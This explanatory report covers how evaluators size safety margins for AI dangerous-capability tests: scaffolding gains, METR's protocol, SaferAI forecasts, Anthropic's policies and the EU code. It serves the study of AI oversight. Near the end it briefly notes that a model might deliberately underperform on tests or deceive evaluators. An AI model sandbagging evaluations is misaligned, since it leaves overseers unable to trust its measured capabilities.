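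5. Give both sides equal tuning effort. The old scaffold should get as many trial runs and revisions as the new one, and the old model as much prompt work as the new model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* allows each optimiser four full passes through the development tasks and four through the validation tasks. A team that has already spent months on one side can record the hours and trial runs for each, then give the neglected side a fixed period of tuning before the final test.

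## Using the comparison in safety margins and forecasts

Scaffolds keep improving and budgets keep growing after a safety test, so evaluators want a tested model to score well below the level they consider dangerous. The required gap is a *safety margin*, and evaluators base its size partly on past scaffolding gains.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 30% (with a standard error of 3 points) using the best public scaffold and a budget of $20 per task. The next full test is six months away.

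The evaluator has to estimate how far the score could rise by then. On these tasks, the last model generation added 15 points in a fixed scaffold. With earlier models, six months of scaffold development added about 0.4 times as much as a new generation, which here would be 6 points. The evaluator expects larger budgets to add another 4, so the expected score is 40%. Past gains varied around their average with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Being 95% sure that the score will stay below the threshold takes 1.64 times that uncertainty:

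upper limit = 30 + 10 + 1.64 × 5 = 48.2%

The model narrowly passes. The margin is 18.2 points (10 for the expected gain and 8.2 for uncertainty), so a model that scored above 31.8% would have failed.

The result depends on how much past data the evaluator has. If the 4-point standard deviation came from only four earlier models, properly allowing for the small sample would raise the upper limit to just over 50%, and the model would fail.

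The expected gain must also be measured from the scaffold used in the test. The evaluator here already used the best public scaffold, so the 6 points cover only improvements beyond it. The 30% already includes the gain from replacing a simple loop with that scaffold, so adding that gain would count it twice.

### Typical users, the best public system and attackers

The calculation above concerns the best performance available to the public. A typical user has a weaker scaffold and spends less. A well-funded attacker can fine-tune a stolen model, build a scaffold for one purpose and spend far more on each task. Each case needs its own test, as this continuation of the example shows:

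| Case | Scaffold and budget per task | Starting score | Expected gain | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Vendor's product, $2 | 22% | 5 ± 3 | 34% |
| Best public system | Best public scaffold, $20 | 30% | 10 ± 4 | 48% |
| Well-funded attacker | Custom scaffold and fine-tuning, $500 | 30%, from the public scaffold | 16 ± 6 | 57% |

The model fails in the attacker's case largely because the evaluator hasn't measured the attacker's system and must forecast the whole difference. Suppose the evaluator then fine-tunes a copy of the model, builds the custom scaffold and runs the tasks. This is expensive, at $500 per task, but it replaces most of the forecast with a measurement. If the score is 38% and the evaluator expects a further gain of 3 ± 3 points before the next test, the upper limit falls to 38 + 3 + 1.64 × √(3² + 3²), or 48%, and the model passes. It would have failed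 with a score of 42%.

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a larger safety margin because it cannot withdraw the model if the next test goes badly. The margin has to cover years of other people's work on the model.

### METR's 2024 protocol

METR (2024) proposed a procedure of this kind in an example protocol for agents that might do serious harm without human help. The developer improves the agent's prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on development tasks, then runs the agent on separate test tasks. The developer combines the results into one score, adjusts it for further scaling or "n months" of elicitation, and compares it with a threshold.

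The score uses seven levels of task, each containing tasks that take a person about four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator adds up the average success rates for all levels to get L, then converts it to a time horizon:

horizon in hours = 4^L ÷ 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two. These rates add up to an L of 3.34, which corresponds to a horizon of 1.7 hours. A scaffold that raised the success rate by 10 points on five of the seven levels would add 0.5 to L and double the horizon. A margin for later scaffolding, when expressed in terms of the horizon, is therefore a multiple of the measured value.

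METR wanted evaluators to budget at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. It considered elicitation adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score. It also wanted people to read failed runs to check that neither the scaffold nor a faulty task had caused the failure.

If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer has to treat the model as above the threshold unless it repeats all the tasks until the interval falls below it, with a correction for early stopping. More runs reduce only the error in today's measurement, not the uncertainty about the future gain. In the worked example, eliminating the measurement error would lower the upper limit only from 48.2% to 46.6%.

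METR did not recommend a size for the adjustment but referred evaluators to its own experiment, in which its scaffolding work added a statistically insignificant 8 points to GPT-4's score. Its one cautious bound was that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. This bound cannot be used to rule out substantial risk from current frontier models. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, though it calculated that horizon differently.

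METR thought that the right response when a model reaches a threshold would often be to pause and build a better evaluation, as the evaluator did for the attacker's case above. But METR warned that a developer under pressure could design the new evaluation to produce the result it wanted. Writing down the rules for a retest before the first test would make this harder.

### SaferAI's forecast of post-training gains

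An evaluator needs some basis for the expected gain. They could use a conversion such as Metaculus's nine months of model progress, but that figure comes from forecasting bots whose budgets were not matched. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a general rate of gain across tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning data.

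For each technique, they took a compute-equivalent gain from published results and adjusted it by judgement to fit an "average task". They also had to guess how well techniques combine, because two scaffolds that both retry failed code probably add less together than separately. Within each category they built up a running total. They then ranked the category totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and combined them:

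total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is 1 if the categories combine perfectly and 0 if only the largest category counts. The calculation uses 0.6. By late 2023 the category totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which gives a total gain of about 45,000-fold. Multiplying the five numbers would give almost a billion.

The fitted trend was a tenfold increase in compute-equivalent gain per year. With M between 0.3 and 0.8, the annual increase ranged from about fourfold to fortyfold. The central estimate is a factor of about 3.2 over six months. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points on a test, six months of enhancements would add 6 points.

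Lifland, Becker and Campos asked readers not to take the rate too seriously, with good reason. They did not hold inference compute constant. LATS, the tree-search scaffold, raised the scaffolding total from 7 to 44, but they estimated that it used about 160 times the normal inference compute, above their own limit of 100 times for the techniques they meant to include. Developers now use some of the listed techniques, such as training on human instructions and step-by-step reasoning, when they train released models, so applying the full rate to a current model would include gains it already has.

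The trend also combines techniques tested on different models. A safety margin depends on how much one model gains over time, and those gains should slow as people use up the easy improvements. Lifland, Becker and Campos doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended experiments with fixed models and direct forecasts of scores, as in the worked example.

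### What Anthropic's policy required in 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set two triggers for giving a model another full assessment. The first was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms. The second was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including scaffolds. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no metric for the effect of these methods.

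The two triggers are roughly consistent with SaferAI's rate. At tenfold a year, post-training gains would reach a factor of four after about seven months. But across the range of estimates, the time ranges from four and a half months to a year, so the agreement only weakly supports choosing six months.

Anthropic's policy required a full assessment to show that researchers could not get dangerous results from the model with the resources of a realistic attacker, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic would test versions without safety training, because that training could hide a capability. It also committed to forecasting informally how much results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next assessment. The policy included a safety margin for techniques available to a moderately resourced group, in case someone modified or stole the model,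 but did not require one for surprising advances.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was more specific, with a sixfold buffer and 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped these numbers in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. It also lengthened the interval for post-training gains from three months to six, because frequent tests had left teams too little time for thorough ones.

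### What the 2026 policy and the EU code require

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all publicly deployed models and the evidence about their capabilities. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model. The policy no longer has a trigger for accumulated elicitation work, and it sets no standard for the scaffold or budget used in tests. Older models therefore appear in regular reports, but the policy does not clearly require Anthropic to retest them with newer scaffolds.

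The policy describes whose performance matters. One threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a well-resourced team trying to develop new ones, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Testing each threshold properly would take a different scaffold and budget.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more explicit rules on elicitation in an appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimise the chance that a test understates the model's abilities, including through deception by the model. The methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected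 use of the model. Evaluators may have to adapt inference compute, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning to do this.

The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers start in August 2026. The phrase "state of the art" keeps the requirement current as scaffolds improve, but it leaves room for argument about which scaffold and budget are good enough.

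The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation by November 2025. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not mentioned any for the models it examined, though they may have done some without reporting it. The other three had reported quite different things:

| Developer and model | Examples of reported elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits and automatic summaries in cyber tests; prompts revised after studying failures in weapons tests |
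| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges; custom training and scaffolding, without details of which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; machine-learning tests with 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours |

Google DeepMind's two machine-learning setups each total about 32 hours, so comparing them is similar to comparing short and long runs with the same total time. Most of the other entries name a technique without showing how much it raised the score. Readers need to know that gain to judge whether more elicitation would have changed the result.

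### The dispute over untapped abilities

Safety researchers disagree about how much ability remains hidden in released models after normal elicitation. If a lot remains hidden, a safety margin based on past scaffolding gains could be much too small.

People who expect models to have large hidden abilities note that users discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only after its release. Models that reason at length before answering reached the public only in late 2024, which suggests that earlier models had potential that nobody had drawn out through training. Scaffolds still produce large gains on some tests, as Tycho did for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

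They add that fast releases leave little time to develop scaffolds for any one model. Thousands of researchers spent years working with older models such as BERT, released in 2018. A flagship model now has a successor within months, so an engineer usually gains more by switching to the new model than by improving the old one. Popular tasks also change, from chat in 2023 to coding agents more recently. A small measured gain from scaffolding may therefore mean only that people stopped looking for better scaffolds early.

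Sceptics argue that developers now do most of the elicitation during training, since reinforcement learning should bring out most of what a model can do on tasks and budgets similar to those in training. METR's experiments support this for coding and other general computer tasks. OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 about three times as much as METR's scaffolding did, and Claude Code and Codex later failed to beat METR's own scaffolds. Sceptics also say that many failures look like poor understanding, for example when a model works with complicated code it has not seen before, and that a scaffold can do little about this. Some elicitation methods also rely on detailed instructions from a person, so the model is not doing all of the work.

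One test would be to give a model from 12 or 18 months ago the best scaffold anyone can build today and see whether it matches a current model. As a partial example, GPT-5.6 Sol with Tycho scored about the same on ARC-AGI-3's public games as the newer GPT-6 Astra did in a simple harness. AISI's results suggest that older models may not catch up, because newer models solved tasks that older ones had not solved even with large budgets, but those tests used only a simple scaffold.

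Each side is probably right about different tasks. Hidden ability is likely to be small on short coding tasks with automatic checks, which developers train for heavily. It could be much larger on long or unusual work, where models get less training and scaffolds get less attention. Failed attempts to elicit more ability, however many, don't prove an upper limit, especially if a model might deliberately underperform.

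The argument about fast releases also matters more for some decisions than for others. Ordinary customers will move to the next model before anyone has fully explored the old one, but a thief with stolen weights may have to use the same model for years, as would everyone else if governments paused the training of new ones. The safety margin in those cases should be wider than the gains engineers achieved during a normal release cycle.

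### Double counting in forecasts

Safety evaluators need to know how much one model can improve after release, while forecasters usually want to know how good the best system will be. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos separate three trends that are easy to confuse:

| Trend | Models | Scaffolds and other enhancements | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
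| Fixed model | Stay the same | Improve | Safety margin for a released or stolen model |
| Fixed enhancements | Improve | Stay the same | Measuring the generational gain |
| Actual progress | Improve | Improve | Forecasting the best system |

A trend in record scores already includes past improvements in scaffolds and, usually, past growth in budgets. Suppose the best score on a test is 40% and has been rising by 12 points a year, with 8 of those points coming from newer models and 4 from better scaffolds and larger budgets. If the trend continues, the best score in two years will be 64%. A forecaster who then adds 4 points a year for scaffolding will predict 72%, which counts two years of scaffold and budget gains twice.

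An adjustment makes sense only if future gains will differ from past gains. If scaffolds and budgets will add 6 points a year instead of 4, the forecaster should add the extra 2 points a year and predict 68%. If 3 of the original 4 points came from budget growth that is about to stop, the forecast should fall to 58%.

A forecaster can also start from the fixed-enhancement trend, but then has to separate the current scaffolding gain from its growth. In the same example, suppose today's best model scores 33% in a simple loop and 40% in the best scaffold with a larger budget. Two years of model progress add 16 points. The forecaster adds the existing 7-point gap once, then another 8 points for two years of growth in that gap. The result is 33 + 16 + 7 + 8 = 64%, the same as before. Adding the full 7 points every year would count the existing gain more than once.

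Published trends differ in how much scaffolding they include. Epoch AI's capability index includes OpenAI's Pro settings among its record-holders, so a forecaster should not add the whole gain from such settings to the index's trend. METR measured its time horizons with more than one scaffold, so their trend may also include some scaffolding progress. Before adding a scaffolding gain to either trend, a forecaster should check which scaffolds and budgets produced that trend's earliest and latest points.
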